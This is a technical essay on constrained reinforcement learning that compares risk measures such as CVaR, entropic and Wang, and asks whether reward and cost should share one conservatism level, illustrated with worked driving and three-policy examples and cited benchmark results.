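# One Level of Risk Aversion or Several: Conservatism toward Reward and Cost in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

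## Cost limits, risk measures and kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds further numbers, the costs, and requires their totals to stay under set limits. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must reach its destination while avoiding collisions, obeying traffic rules and staying within the physical limits of its engine.

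A policy's rewards and costs are uncertain in advance, so many methods are pessimistic about the reward, the costs or both. The conservatism level of a quantity is how pessimistic a method is about it. The reward and each constrained cost count as objectives here, since a designer can choose a level for any of them. Whether all objectives should share one level is an open question.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

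The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to work by Eitan Altman in the 1990s. It consists of states, actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, a cost function $C$, a cost limit $d$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards and costs. A policy $\pi$ then has two scores, its expected reward return and its expected cost return:

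$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The task is to maximise $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$. If there are several costs, each has its own function $C_i$ and limit $d_i$.

A popular approach turns the limit into a penalty and solves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

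The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much expected reward is needed to offset each unit of expected cost. At $\lambda=2$, a manoeuvre that adds 3 to the expected reward and 1 to the expected cost is worth making; at $\lambda=4$ it is not. To see how $\lambda$ can enforce the limit, suppose that the policy is chosen first and $\lambda$ is then chosen to minimise the expression. If the policy exceeds the limit, increasing $\lambda$ drives the expression towards minus infinity. If the policy is under the limit, the minimising $\lambda$ is zero and only the reward remains. The displayed problem has the opposite order, with $\lambda$ first, and the two orders give the same value only if there is no duality gap. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) credits Paternain and colleagues with proving that constrained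 reinforcement learning on expected values has no duality gap under mild assumptions.

In training, the policy and the multiplier take turns. The policy moves a step towards a higher value of $J_R-\lambda J_C$, and then the multiplier moves according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\kappa\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small step size. With a limit of 25 and $\kappa=0.01$, a cost of 35 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 at each update. The dearer cost pushes the policy towards safer behaviour, and once the cost has dropped to 20, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 at each update, down to zero if the limit never binds again. The template in Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also puts a ceiling on $\lambda$ and makes it change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has roughly settled at one price before the price moves. Even then, they point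 out, the procedure can only promise a local solution, because the Lagrangian need not be convex in the policy's parameters.

The multiplier tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced this to the update rule. The rule adds up past violations, so $\lambda$ is still high when the cost has come back under the limit, and still low when the cost starts to climb again. On one simulated robot task with a limit of 200, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They made $\lambda$ also respond to the current size of the violation and its rate of change, which damped the oscillations. The problem persists. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to damp the oscillations, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier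 Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier.

According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark suite, a high initial $\lambda$ makes early exploration safer but can interfere with the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. An agent halfway through training can therefore look timid or reckless because of its initial $\lambda$ rather than its conservatism levels, and an experiment on those levels has to separate the two effects.

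### Risk measures on a cost

A limit on $J_C$ constrains the average cost, so a policy that has low cost on most runs but wrecks the vehicle on a few can satisfy it. A risk measure $\rho$ maps a distribution of outcomes to one number. A risk-averse constraint replaces $J_C(\pi)\le d$ with $\rho(Z)\le d$, where $Z$ is the random total cost of a run.

Suppose a driving policy has a total cost of 10 with probability 0.80, 30 with probability 0.15 (a scrape) and 100 with probability 0.05 (a crash). The mean cost is $8+4.5+5=17.5$, which is below a limit of 25.

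Value at risk (VaR) is a single point of the cost distribution. For a tail fraction $q$, it is the smallest cost that the policy stays at or below with probability at least $1-q$. At $q=0.1$ the VaR here is 30, because the cost is 10 or less in only 80% of runs and 30 or less in 95%. Limiting VaR to $d$ is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of exceeding $d$ to be at most $q$. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) object in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that VaR ignores how large the costs above it are. If the crash cost 10,000 instead of 100, the VaR at $q=0.1$ would still be 30.

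Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the tail. At tail fraction $q$ it is the mean of the worst share $q$ of outcomes. The worst tenth of runs in the example consists of the 5% that crash and another 5% that scrape, so the CVaR at $q=0.1$ is half of 100 plus half of 30, or 65. The general formula, from Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z-\nu)^+\bigr]\right\},$$

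where $(x)^+$ is the larger of $x$ and 0, and VaR attains the minimum. With $\nu=30$ it gives $30+10\times 0.05\times 70=65$, as it should. Many papers instead write CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost reaches VaR. That shortcut is sound for continuous distributions, the case to which *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (2023) restricts it. For the driving example it fails: the average over runs that cost 30 or more is 47.5, and the average over runs that cost more than 30 is 100.

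At $q=1$ the tail is the whole distribution and CVaR is the mean. Smaller values of $q$ are more cautious. Most papers write $\alpha$ instead of $q$, but they disagree about what it stands for. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, use it for the tail fraction, the worst share of outcomes. Montenegro and colleagues use it for the complement, with a factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ in the formula. Chow and colleagues use the complement in their formula but write "worst-case $\alpha$-fraction" in their prose. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, switch from one meaning to the other between two equations. In the driving example, "CVaR at 0.9" is 18.3, close to the mean, if 0.9 is the tail fraction, and 65 if it is the complement. From here on, every CVaR level is a tail fraction $q$, converted where a paper uses the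 complement.

The entropic risk measure takes the whole distribution into account through an exponential:

$$\rho_\theta(Z)=\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\theta Z}\bigr],\qquad \theta>0.$$

For small $\theta$ it is close to the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance, as Prashanth and Fu show by a series expansion. The example has a variance of 408.75, so at $\theta=0.01$ the approximation gives 19.5, and the exact value is 20.1. At $\theta=0.05$ the exact value is 44.8, because the exponential makes the crash dominate.

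Distortion risk measures work on the probabilities. A distortion function $g$ rises from $g(0)=0$ to $g(1)=1$, and for a cost that is never negative the measure is

$$\rho_g(Z)=\int_0^\infty g\bigl(P(Z>z)\bigr)\,dz.$$

In the example this comes to $10+20\,g(0.20)+70\,g(0.05)$. If $g(u)=u$, the result is the mean. If $g(u)=\min(u/q,1)$, the result is CVaR, and at $q=0.1$ the sum is again $10+20+35=65$. The Wang transform uses $g(u)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\eta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting $\eta=1$ raises the 5% chance of a crash to about 26% and gives a value of 39.4. For a normally distributed cost, the Wang transform is the mean plus $\eta$ standard deviations. A positive $\eta$ is cautious when applied to a cost. In work on returns the sign can flip, as in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023), where a negative $\eta$ is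 cautious.

Spectral risk measures apply the same idea by weighting the quantiles of the cost. They have the form $\int_0^1 \varphi(u)F^{-1}(u)\,du$, where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile and the weights $\varphi$ are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never decrease as the cost rises. CVaR puts weight $1/q$ on the worst share $q$ of outcomes and none on the rest. The Wang transform gives every quantile positive weight, $\varphi(u)=\exp(\eta\,\Phi^{-1}(u)-\eta^2/2)$. So if the ordinary run in the example cost 15 instead of 10, the Wang value would rise, while the CVaR at $q=0.1$ would stay at 65. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) includes a mixture that gives weight $\omega$ to the mean and the rest to CVaR.

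One more family, the optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs), generalises the formula for CVaR. For a cost, an OCE is

$$\inf_t\bigl\{t+\mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)]\bigr\}$$

with a convex penalty function $g$ in place of the distortion function above. The penalty $g(x)=x^+/q$ gives back CVaR, and $g(x)=(e^{\theta x}-1)/\theta$ gives the entropic measure. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) also lists mean-variance models among the special cases. The attraction for reinforcement learning is that, once $t$ is fixed, what remains is an ordinary expectation, and Lee and colleagues can hand it to an existing algorithm with a modified reward.

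| Measure of the example cost | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 17.5 |
| VaR | $q=0.1$ | 30 |
| CVaR | $q=0.5$ | 25 |
| CVaR | $q=0.1$ | 65 |
| Entropic | $\theta=0.05$ | 44.8 |
| Wang | $\eta=1$ | 39.4 |

Theorists prefer coherent risk measures. A coherent measure never decreases when the cost rises in every outcome, increases by the same amount as any fixed cost that is added, doubles when every cost doubles, and does not penalise diversification (convexity). CVaR and the other spectral measures have all four properties, and a distortion measure for costs is coherent exactly when $g$ is concave. VaR is not convex. The entropic measure is convex but does not scale with the cost, so a change of units changes how cautious a given $\theta$ is, which is awkward if the same $\theta$ is meant to express the same caution toward reward and cost.

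### From costs to rewards

High values are bad for a cost and good for a reward. A risk measure $\rho$ for costs therefore needs two changes of sign before it suits a reward $X$:

$$\rho^+(X)=-\rho(-X).$$

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses this form. For example, a reward of 100 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1 becomes a cost of −100 or −20 when negated. The worst fifth of that cost is half −20 and half −100, so it averages −60. Changing the sign again gives 60, the average of the lowest fifth of rewards, compared with a mean of 92. Without the sign changes, the formula would average the highest fifth of rewards and return 100, which is optimistic.

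The random quantity to which the measure is applied also matters. Chow and colleagues, like McCarthy and colleagues, apply CVaR to the total discounted cost of a run. Lee and colleagues apply it to the reward of single steps, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action, which captures bad steps even when they average out over a run. Prashanth and Fu illustrate the difference using variance instead of CVaR. One policy incurs a cost of 0 at every step, and another alternates between 100 and −100. Both have a long-run average of 0 with no variance, so only a per-step measure distinguishes them. Therefore, $q=0.1$ in one paper is not necessarily comparable with $q=0.1$ in another.

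### Critics and their disagreement

The agent has to estimate $J_R$ and $J_C$, and it uses critics to do so. A critic is a learned function, nowadays a neural network, that predicts the future reward $Q_R(s,a)$ or the future cost $Q_C(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In the Lagrangian methods that *SGPC* (2026) builds on, the policy update favours actions with a high $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$. A distributional critic predicts quantiles of the return instead of its mean, so the agent can compute a CVaR by averaging the quantiles in the tail.

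Critics make errors, and a common way to detect them is to train several from different starting weights. Such an ensemble tends to agree where data are plentiful and to diverge where they are scarce. An uncertainty penalty uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the predictions to shift their mean $\mu$ in the pessimistic direction,

$$\mu_R-\beta_R\,\sigma_R\ \text{ for the reward},\qquad \mu_C+\beta_C\,\sigma_C\ \text{ for a cost},$$

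and the multiples $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ are the conservatism levels. With two reward critics that predict 40 and 60, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation 10, so $\beta_R=1$ amounts to trusting the lower critic. McCarthy and colleagues reverse both signs when their agent explores, because there they want it to try actions about which the critics are unsure. Nor is disagreement a direct reading of danger. *BCPPO* (2026), which trains an ensemble of cost critics, warns that their spread can come from thin data or from unstable training, and that neither proves an action unsafe.

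### Three kinds of uncertainty on one track

Suppose a small car is learning to drive fast on a dry gravel track. It takes a familiar corner at the same speed a hundred times, and in three of those runs a loose stone spins it round. This is outcome randomness (aleatoric uncertainty in the papers), the chance that remains in a known environment however much the car practises. A risk measure on the distribution of returns is the tool for handling it.

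When the car approaches a corner it has never taken above walking pace, its critics' predictions for full speed may all be poor. This estimation uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) shrinks with every lap through the corner, and a penalty on critic disagreement is meant to keep the car's speed down until the predictions improve. Stachowicz and Levine, who trained a real tenth-scale rally car off-road, argue that estimation uncertainty is the larger source of catastrophic failures during training, while outcome randomness is the larger source once the policy has settled.

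Finally, the owner takes the car to a track where it has rained. The car could not have learned from more laps on dry gravel which surface it would meet. Queeney and Benosman call this model uncertainty, and methods represent it with a set of possible environments or a distribution over them. Robust methods train for the worst environment in a set. Domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings and optimises the average over them, which is risk-neutral. Queeney and Benosman apply a risk measure to a distribution of transition models and keep an expectation over the chance events within each model. CVaR can therefore concern any of the three uncertainties, depending on the distribution it is applied to.

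Outcome randomness and estimation uncertainty are also less clearly separated in practice than on the track. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes how to separate them with an ensemble of distributional critics. Suppose one critic predicts a cost of 10 or 30 with equal probability, and a second predicts 20 or 40. Averaging them at each quantile gives 15 or 35, and the variance of that distribution, 100, estimates the outcome randomness. Each critic differs from the average by 5 at each quantile, which adds a variance of 25 for estimation uncertainty. But if an agent pools the predictions into one distribution before it applies CVaR, both kinds of uncertainty affect the tail. For example, if one critic is certain that the return will be 40 and another is certain that it will be 60, neither predicts any outcome randomness, and the average of their separate CVaRs is 50.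 The pooled CVaR at $q=0.5$ is 40. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling never makes the result less cautious, and they deliberately use it to cover both kinds of uncertainty with one setting.

### A limit, a multiplier and a conservatism level

The limit $d$, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the conservatism level all make an agent more careful about costs, and they are easy to confuse. The designer sets the limit, in units of cost, according to how much harm is tolerable. The multiplier is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost, and in the standard method training finds it. The conservatism level determines which number the agent compares with the limit. The algorithm of McCarthy and colleagues therefore takes a risk level, a multiplier and a cost threshold as separate inputs.

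With a limit of 25, the driving policy that costs 10, 30 or 100 satisfies a constraint on mean cost, because its mean is 17.5, and $\lambda$ decreases. Under a CVaR constraint at $q=0.1$ with the same limit, the policy's CVaR of 65 exceeds the limit by 40, and $\lambda$ increases. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, report that multiplier updates based on CVaR give a stronger violation signal than updates based on the mean. The direction of that result follows from the definition, since the CVaR of a cost is never below its mean.

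Tightening a limit on mean cost cannot replace lowering $q$. Suppose a steady policy costs exactly 20 on every run. Any limit on the mean that admits it also admits the driving policy, which sometimes crashes but has a lower mean cost. A CVaR limit of 25 at $q=0.1$ admits the steady policy and rules out the driving policy. Raising $\lambda$ by hand cannot replace lowering $q$ either, because it multiplies the agent's existing cost estimate without correcting any optimism in that estimate or in the reward estimate.

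A problem with one reward and two costs has two limits, two multipliers and three conservatism levels. Lee and colleagues use a single level for the reward and all the constraints in their CVaR problem to keep the exposition simple, but note that the levels can differ.

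## What a shared conservatism level is, and when it loses reward

The simplest choice is to give every objective the same level. To define that choice exactly, let $X$ be the total reward of a run and $Z_i$ the total of cost $i$, and write the cautious problem as

$$\max_\pi\ \rho^+_{\ell_R}(X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_{\ell_i}(Z_i)\le d_i\ \text{ for each cost } i.$$

Here $\rho_\ell$ and $\rho^+_\ell$ are the pessimistic scores of a cost and a reward at level $\ell$. The setting is uniform if it applies the same kind of caution to the reward and every cost, and all the levels are equal, $\ell_R=\ell_1=\dots=\ell_m$. It is objective-specific if the designer chooses each level separately.

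By this definition, the ordinary constrained problem is uniform, since it uses the mean ($q=1$) for every objective. The method of McCarthy and colleagues is objective-specific because it maximises the mean reward but limits the CVaR of the cost. The experiments of Lee and colleagues are also objective-specific, since they apply CVaR only to the constraint, although their formulas share one level. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) maximise $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[g(G)]\le 0$, where $G$ lists the total reward and costs of a run. The designer can make $f$, $g$ or both cautious.

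Some methods share a conservatism level by applying the same risk measure to the reward and the costs. Queeney and Benosman, for example, allow separate measures in their theory but use the Wang transform with $\eta=0.75$ for both objectives in their experiments. Other methods use the same multiplier for critic disagreement, $\beta_R=\beta_C$. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that does this by taking the more pessimistic of two critics for each objective ($\beta_R=\beta_C=1$).

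The remaining form is a shared set of possible environments. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, define it as

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{p}[X]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{p'\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{p'}[Z]\le d,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set. The reward counts at its lowest expected value over the set and the cost at its highest. They also define a version that uses the set for the cost only and takes the expected reward in a single environment.

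### Equal settings, unequal caution

Equal numbers need not produce equal caution. Suppose that the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of 4 for the reward and 1 for the cost. With $\beta=1$, the reward estimate loses 4 and the cost estimate gains 1. How much each change matters to the policy depends on the Lagrange multiplier, because the agent scores an action by

$$(\mu_R-\beta\sigma_R)-\lambda(\mu_C+\beta\sigma_C)=\mu_R-\lambda\mu_C-\beta(\sigma_R+\lambda\sigma_C).$$

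At $\lambda=2$, uncertainty about the reward lowers the score by 4 and uncertainty about the cost lowers it by 2. The two penalties are equal at $\lambda=4$, and caution about the cost has no effect at $\lambda=0$. Because $\lambda$ changes during training, the relative size of the penalties changes too, even though $\beta$ stays fixed.

The kind of signal alone can cause the difference in spread. Li and colleagues considered a survival signal that is 1 while a simulated robot stays upright and 0 when it falls. Failures are rare, so the signal is nearly constant and the safety critics' predictions bunch together. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues added the robot's forward speed to the safety signal.

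How conservative CVaR is at a given $q$ depends on the shape of the distribution, but not on the units. A cost that is the same on every run has the same CVaR at every $q$, while $q=0.1$ can remove most of the value of a reward with a bad tail. With the entropic measure, a change of units alone can move a fixed $\theta$ a long way along the trade-off between expected performance and risk aversion that *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes. Take a cost of 0 or 10 euros with equal probability, and $\theta=0.1$. The entropic value is 6.2 euros, somewhat above the mean of 5. Counted in ten-cent coins, the cost is 0 or 100, and the same $\theta$ gives 93 coins, or 9.3 euros, which is close to the worst case.

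When reward and cost share a set of environments, the worst environment for the reward may differ from the worst one for the cost. Suppose the set contains one car with a weak motor and another with worn brakes. The reward score comes from the first car and the cost score from the second, so the agent prepares for a car with both faults, which the set does not contain. Mankowitz and colleagues recommend caution about the cost only for tasks in which changes to the environment affect the constraint much more than the return.

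### Three policies and one limit

Suppose a designer has to choose one of three policies, with a cost limit of 10.

| Policy | Reward | Mean reward | Worst-tenth reward | Cost | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 100 (90%) or 20 (10%) | 92 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 (90%) or 50 (10%) | 5 | 50 |

If both objectives use the mean, C wins. But one in ten runs of C has a cost five times the limit, so the designer switches the cost to CVaR at $q=0.1$, which rules C out. If the reward also uses CVaR at this level, A scores 50 and B scores 20, so A wins, with a mean reward of 50. If the reward still uses the mean, B wins with 92. Sharing the level therefore loses 42 points of mean reward. It also lowers the cost from 8 to 4, but this has no benefit under the constraint, since both A and B meet the limit in the tail.

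A milder shared level would have avoided this. When $q$ is above 0.1, the worst share $q$ of B's runs contains all the bad ones and some good ones, so B's reward score is

$$\frac{0.1\times 20+(q-0.1)\times 100}{q}=100-\frac{8}{q}.$$

This exceeds A's 50 when $q$ is above 0.16. The CVaR of C's cost is $5/q$, which is above the limit of 10 when $q$ is below 0.5. Every shared $q$ between 0.16 and 0.5 therefore rules out C and selects B. At $q=0.25$, the CVaR is 68 for B's reward and 20 for C's cost. A designer who tries several shared levels will find B and lose no reward by sharing.

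That range disappears if C's bad runs have probability 0.03 instead of 0.1. The CVaR of its cost is then $1.5/q$, so C passes the limit at any $q$ of 0.15 or more. A shared level below 0.15 selects A, a shared level of 0.15 or above selects C, and no shared level selects B. A designer who cares about the worst tenth of runs still cannot accept C, whose cost averages 15 in those runs, and needs separate levels to get B. Sharing a level therefore loses reward when no single level is both strict enough for the cost and lenient enough for the reward.

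The example does not let the designer choose between policies at random. If it did, choosing C with probability 1/21 and B otherwise would give a cost CVaR of exactly 10 at $q=0.1$ and raise the mean reward to 92.9. Constraints on mean cost leave much more room for mixing policies in this way. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that under such constraints an optimal solution can combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour.

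### The argument for separate levels

The reasoning behind the example generalises to an argument against sharing:

1. The reward and the costs carry different stakes. A low reward is disappointing, while a high cost is dangerous.
2. Caution about the reward lowers the mean reward that the agent can attain.
3. Caution about the reward does not help the agent to meet a cost limit.
4. Therefore a level that is strict enough for the costs is too strict for the reward.

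One of the propositions accompanying *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) is that safety is not absolute and its definition should follow varying risk requirements. This supports fitting the level to the application, but it doesn't settle whether the reward should have the milder level. The reward is only the quantity the designer chose to maximise, and sometimes a shortfall in it is itself the harm. Lee and colleagues mention an investor who wants to limit the risk of losing money more than to maximise the average return. Or suppose the reward in the example is the number of patients an ambulance service reaches in time, and the cost is fuel. The 10% of runs in which B scores 20 are then the disasters, and $q=0.1$ on the reward is a sensible level.

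If an agent knows its environment and optimises exactly, caution cannot raise its mean reward, because by definition no policy within the limits does better than the one that maximises mean reward. Real training does not optimise exactly, and caution changes how it proceeds. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) combined pessimism about the reward with a limit on the mean cost. Their algorithm collects a batch of complete runs, ranks them by total reward and uses the ranks to weight the runs in the policy update. A pessimistic profile gives the worst runs more weight. In six environments of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that navigate around obstacles, they report higher rewards than risk-neutral training at the permitted cost. They attribute this to better exploration and a constant focus on situations that the agent handles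 badly, and they recommend only moderate pessimism.

Strong pessimism can ruin training. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that optimised the worst 5% of runs in a maze. After about ten updates, these were almost all runs in which the agent neither took the risky short path nor reached the target, each with a return of −32. Up to half of the runs in a batch were reaching the target by a safe, longer path, but their returns were too high to be in the worst 5%, so the optimiser did not use them. The paper calls this "blindness to success" and fixes it with a schedule that relaxes the risk level during training.

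Errors in the critics are another reason for some caution about the reward. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. If ten actions are all worth 50 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate averages about 65. The critic then uses this inflated number to learn the value of the previous state, and the error spreads. Li and colleagues identify this bias as a cause of unstable learning and pessimistic estimates from several critics as a common remedy. Setting $\beta_R=0$ leaves the bias in place, so the policy may favor actions for rewards that do not exist. Li and colleagues also warn that a separate pessimistic bound on each objective can be too conservative when the errors in the two estimates are negatively correlated.

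The guarantee about mean reward also does not hold when the environment changes after training. Mankowitz and colleagues trained agents on six simulated control tasks, with three variations of each task in the set of environments, and tested them on nine or ten variations outside the set. They built their methods on two existing algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The table shows averages over the test variations, with D4PG first. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit, and penalised return is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot.

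| Caution about | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 / 599 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 491 / 411 |
| Reward only | 708 / 686 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 542 / 500 |
| Cost only | 684 / 674 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 579 / 556 |
| Both | 734 / 752 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 635 / 653 |

Adding caution about the reward raised the return in all four comparisons, and the uniform setting had the highest return. An objective-specific compromise, tested with D4PG, used the average over the set for the reward and the worst case for the cost. Its return of 723 and overshoot of 0.12 were both slightly worse than the uniform setting's. The reported spreads around the returns are between 57 and 93 points, wider than most of these differences, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one gain. Queeney and Benosman's uniform setting also earned more reward than standard training in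 changed environments.

Caution about the cost can also reduce reward. McCarthy and colleagues note that it shrinks the set of policies that meet the limit, and in one maze it kept their risk-averse baseline from reaching the goal. But the loss can be small, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires found when they compared two versions of their agent on a simulated driving task. With a constraint on the mean, the average cost stayed just below the budget, but some runs cost more than twice the budget. When the constraint instead penalised only the cost above the budget, the expected excess fell almost to zero, with a relatively small reduction in return. They also cite earlier methods whose stricter constraints improved results on benchmarks that measure average cost. If an experiment makes an agent more cautious about reward and cost at the same time, a drop in reward could come from either change.

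The claim that caution about the reward does not help with a cost limit is better supported. In the exact problem, $\ell_R$ does not appear in the constraints, so it cannot change which policies are permissible. Consistent with this, Mankowitz and colleagues found that caution about the reward alone left the overshoot almost unchanged, while caution about the cost alone reduced it by more than a third. But $\ell_R$ affects which permissible policy is optimal, and a single event may both lower the reward and raise the cost. When one of the robots of Li and colleagues falls, it loses its survival signal and its forward progress together.

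If C's 10% of bad runs are restored and each also wipes out the reward, C earns 110 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximises mean reward under a limit on mean cost still chooses C, whose mean reward is 99. With CVaR on the reward, C scores $110-11/q$ and B scores $100-8/q$, so B beats C whenever $q$ is below 0.3. Applying CVaR to the reward alone, with any $q$ between 0.16 and 0.3, therefore selects B and avoids the policy that crashes. This protection depends on the payoffs. If C earned 150 on its good runs, it would score 90 at $q=0.25$, compared with 68 for B, and the agent would choose C again.

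Markowitz and colleagues also report that pessimism reduced costs when there was no constraint. This is weak evidence on this point, because the unconstrained version of their algorithm adds reward and cost into one total and applies pessimism to that total.

The argument that a shared level wastes reward holds if the tail of the reward matters less than the tail of the cost, caution about the reward brings no benefit in training or in changed environments, and no single level suits both objectives. The original three-policy example meets the first two conditions but not the third.

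### Which comparisons are informative

Let $V(\ell_R,\ell_C)$ measure how good the resulting policy is, by any standard that the designer likes. Every shared level is also a pair of levels, so

$$\max_{\ell_R,\ \ell_C}V(\ell_R,\ell_C)\ \ge\ \max_{\ell}V(\ell,\ell).$$

The best separate setting can never be worse than the best shared one, so an experiment in which separate levels win proves little. The size of the gap is informative, and so is the amount of tuning needed to find the best pair, since ten candidate levels per objective make 100 pairs to try instead of ten shared levels. Li and colleagues list having one multiplier to tune instead of two as an advantage of their method. Comparing one untuned shared level with the best of many pairs favours separate levels.

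The inequality also does not apply to a pair of levels that a designer picks without searching. In the original example, using the mean for the cost and $q=0.1$ for the reward would select C, the only policy whose tail cost exceeds the limit.

What counts as a loss depends on the choice of $V$. By mean reward, A is 42 points worse than B. By the average of the worst tenth of rewards, A is 30 points better, so the designer who used the mean for the reward made the mistake. The results of Mankowitz and colleagues show the same dependence. By return alone, agents cautious only about reward score higher than agents cautious only about cost, with 708 against 684 for D4PG and 686 against 674 for DMPO. By penalised return, they score lower, with 542 against 579 for D4PG and 500 against 556 for DMPO. The penalty weight of 1,000 reverses the order because it makes 0.01 of overshoot as bad as losing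 10 points of return.

A designer who wants a high mean reward has no reason to train on the worst tenth of rewards, unless doing so helps exploration, corrects inflated estimates or prepares the agent for a changed environment. If the designer instead wants a high reward in the worst tenth of runs, getting it means accepting A's lower mean.

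## Risk measures on random outcomes: the same for both objectives, or different

Sharing one level of risk aversion between the objective and the constraints can make a problem easier to solve. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) applies one coherent risk measure to the objective and every constraint, and its solution method relies on that choice. The agent minimises one cost, such as damage from collisions, while the constraints limit others, such as fuel.

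### One nested measure for everything

Ahmadi and colleagues do not apply the measure to the total cost of a run. They nest it, so that at every step the agent scores the immediate cost plus the risk of all that follows:

$$\rho^\gamma(c_0,c_1,\dots)=\rho\bigl(c_0+\rho(\gamma c_1+\rho(\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots))\bigr).$$

Nesting keeps preferences consistent over time. If two plans have identical costs until some later date, and the first is at least as good from that date on, the first is also at least as good today. CVaR of the total cost does not guarantee this.

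Nesting also compounds caution. Suppose each of two steps independently costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, with no discounting. At $q=0.1$, each step has a CVaR of 10, so the nested score is 20, while the CVaR of the total cost is 11. The total reaches 20 in only 1% of runs.

Ahmadi and colleagues first prove that the constrained problem equals a Lagrangian problem in which the policy comes first and the multiplier second. This holds for any risk measure, but it doesn't make the problem easier, since neither the objective nor the constraints are convex in the policy. They therefore solve a different problem, over the multiplier and a value $V(s)$ for each state. With one constraint it reads

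$$\max_{V,\ \lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_s p_0(s)V(s)-\lambda d\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\le c(s,a)+\lambda C(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{s,a}(V),$$

for every state and action. Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $c$ is the cost to minimise, $C$ is the constrained cost, and $\rho_{s,a}(V)$ is the one-step risk of the next state's value.

Their main theorem is that the solution is a lower bound on the best achievable value of the original problem. The bound can be loose for two reasons. First, the multiplier is now chosen before the policy, which can create a duality gap. Second, the recursion applies the risk measure once to the sum $c+\lambda C$, and the coherent risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks. For example, let $\lambda=1$, and suppose $c$ is 10 in one tenth of runs, $C$ is 10 in a different tenth, and each is otherwise 0. Each has a CVaR of 10 at $q=0.1$, so their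 risks should add 20 to the Lagrangian. But their sum is 10 in a fifth of runs, so its CVaR is only 10. With the mean in place of CVaR, the risk of the sum equals the sum of the risks, and Ahmadi and colleagues recover the exact linear program for ordinary constrained problems.

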